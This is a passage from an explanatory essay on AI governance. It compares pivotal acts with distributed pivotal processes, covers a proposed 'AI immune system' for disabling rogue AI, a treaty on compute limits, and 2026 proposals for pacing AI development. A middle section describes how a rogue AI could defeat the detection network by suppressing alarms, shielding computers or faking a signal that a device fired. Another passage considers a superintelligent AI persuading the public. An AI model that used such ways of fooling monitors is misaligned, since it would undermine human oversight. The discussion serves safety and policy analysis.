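Critch agrees that humanity may need to change course, but doesn't want a single company, person or AI to plan the change alone. If a laboratory intends to burn everyone's GPUs, its rivals will fear that it might destroy the world by mistake, and will hurry to carry out their own pivotal act first. The laboratory would also need employees willing to violate property laws and national borders. Its chief executive would have reason to worry that one of them might steal the AI on a thumb drive and use it against the company.

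*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* describes an alternative called an "AI immune system", in which the internet is far more secure and a worldwide network of devices can use electromagnetic pulses to disable computers that seem to be running rogue AI. If one institution imposed this on everyone, it would be a pivotal act. Critch proposes instead that some companies design the devices, others build them, and states install them in their own territory. Each step would change less and cause less alarm than a single worldwide intervention. He argues that this approach is safer and more practical than acting alone, but does not predict that it will succeed.

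Yudkowsky replied that the example sounds gentle only because it is vague. He asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused.

Other commenters discussed whether anyone could protect the network against hackers. One pointed out that engineers already know how to build very secure systems, with programs that nobody can alter, few connections to the outside and several computers that check one another. Another accepted this for simple jobs such as playing noughts and crosses. But a system that detects rogue AI has to process complicated information from untrusted computers, and its owners have to keep updating its software. An intelligent opponent could exploit both. It might suppress the alarm, shield some computers from the pulse or send a false message that the device had fired.

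Mistakes could do harm even without an opponent. A network that checked 10,000 data centres every hour would make about 88 million checks a year. If one check in a million gave a false alarm, the network would wrongly disable a data centre about 88 times a year. People could review each alarm before the device fired, but a fast-moving AI might escape in the meantime. Critch's proposal divides the work of building and controlling the system among many institutions, but the system would still need autonomous machinery that fires without waiting for human review.

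### Whether governments would act

Critch also suggested that a company could demonstrate alarming AI abilities to influential outsiders, who would then help bring in regulation. One reply to his earlier post compared this with gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Governments had seen demonstrations and had ideas for regulation but had not banned the research. The same commenter said AI is a harder case, because its worst problems are difficult to notice and companies have far more money at stake. Yudkowsky told Critch to get gain-of-function research banned first.

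The commenter also thought Critch had listed the drawbacks of acting alone without comparing the two strategies. Critch objected that the commenter was ignoring the harm that intending to act alone does before anyone acts. The commenter replied that a single group is several orders of magnitude more likely to succeed, even allowing for how others react to its intention, and that this outweighs everything else.

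The harm from planning a pivotal act matters as much as the act's chance of success, so an act can be far more likely to succeed than a collective effort and still be the worse choice. As an invented example, suppose humanity has a 20 percent chance of survival if nobody plans a pivotal act, and a 15 percent chance if someone plans one and it fails. Suppose also that success by either route guarantees survival. If the act has a 5 percent chance of success, the overall chance of survival is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.15 = 19.3 percent. If a collective effort has only a 0.05 percent chance of success but does no harm when it fails, the overall chance is 0.0005 + 0.9995 × 0.20 = 20.04 percent, even though the act is a hundred times as likely to succeed. The act becomes better than doing nothing once its chance of success exceeds about 5.9 percent.

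As a compromise, another commenter proposed that nobody should found a company to carry out a pivotal act, but that good people who happen to be able to carry one out should do it. This would avoid some of the recruitment problems, but it would do little to reassure rivals who knew about the rule, because they would have to assume that any leading laboratory might act.

One forum writer would use a superintelligent AI only to persuade people. It would demonstrate its power without hurting anyone, explain the danger and a possible remedy to the public, and switch itself off. The writer argues that enforcing a permanent ban on GPUs without public consent would mean permanently suppressing humanity. The persuasion plan has a clear end and leaves no machines behind. Only what people have learned would last, and they would be free to ignore it. But an AI able to convince the whole world of a true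 claim could probably convince it of a false one, so people would have to trust the AI before they could safely listen. The demonstration might also encourage governments to build a similar AI for themselves.

### Limits that governments can lift

Governments could also restrict AI development without using a very capable AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues describe a halt led by the United States and China. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, and officials would have to approve and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. People could still use existing AI systems, but nobody could keep chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s outside a monitored facility.

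At a third of their top speed, 16 H100s would take about 22 days to perform 10^22 operations and almost six years to perform 10^24. A secret project of that size could therefore exceed the lower limit fairly easily, but not the upper one. Better algorithms would weaken both limits, as they would any fixed cap. At the sixfold yearly rate of improvement, a model that needs 10^26 operations now would need only 10^24 after about 2.6 years. The agreement would therefore also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence, and its members could change the thresholds.

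Laws and inspectors might maintain such a halt for decades. It poses no shutdown problem, because the enforcers are people and governments can amend the rules or withdraw. But the halt would probably end if the United States or China withdrew. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the leading Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. They also acknowledge that inspections could leak secrets, that the agreement could help authoritarian governments, and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

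Proposals from the AI industry in 2026 are more modest. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. They said the world does not yet have the technical and political tools to do this. They asked for the option to slow down and did not propose a particular limit.

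In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, goes further. He wants laws that require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside companies. Governments could block models that pose an unacceptable risk. A company would have to wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to help build later ones, and an agency could lengthen this period substantially. Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable. He opposes it because he believes that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are great and that developers can make it safe.

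In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, estimates how much time the waiting period would gain. In the group's model, the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement to an AI model. It would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's own trial of a 14-day wait would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if the company kept it up throughout that period of rapid progress. All these figures are medians of very uncertain forecasts.

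Even the longest of these delays is much shorter than the 1.7 years that would be gained by melting 99.9 percent of the world's chips, assuming the fastest rate of algorithmic progress considered earlier. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the United States' lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate one. If China refused, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without falling behind.
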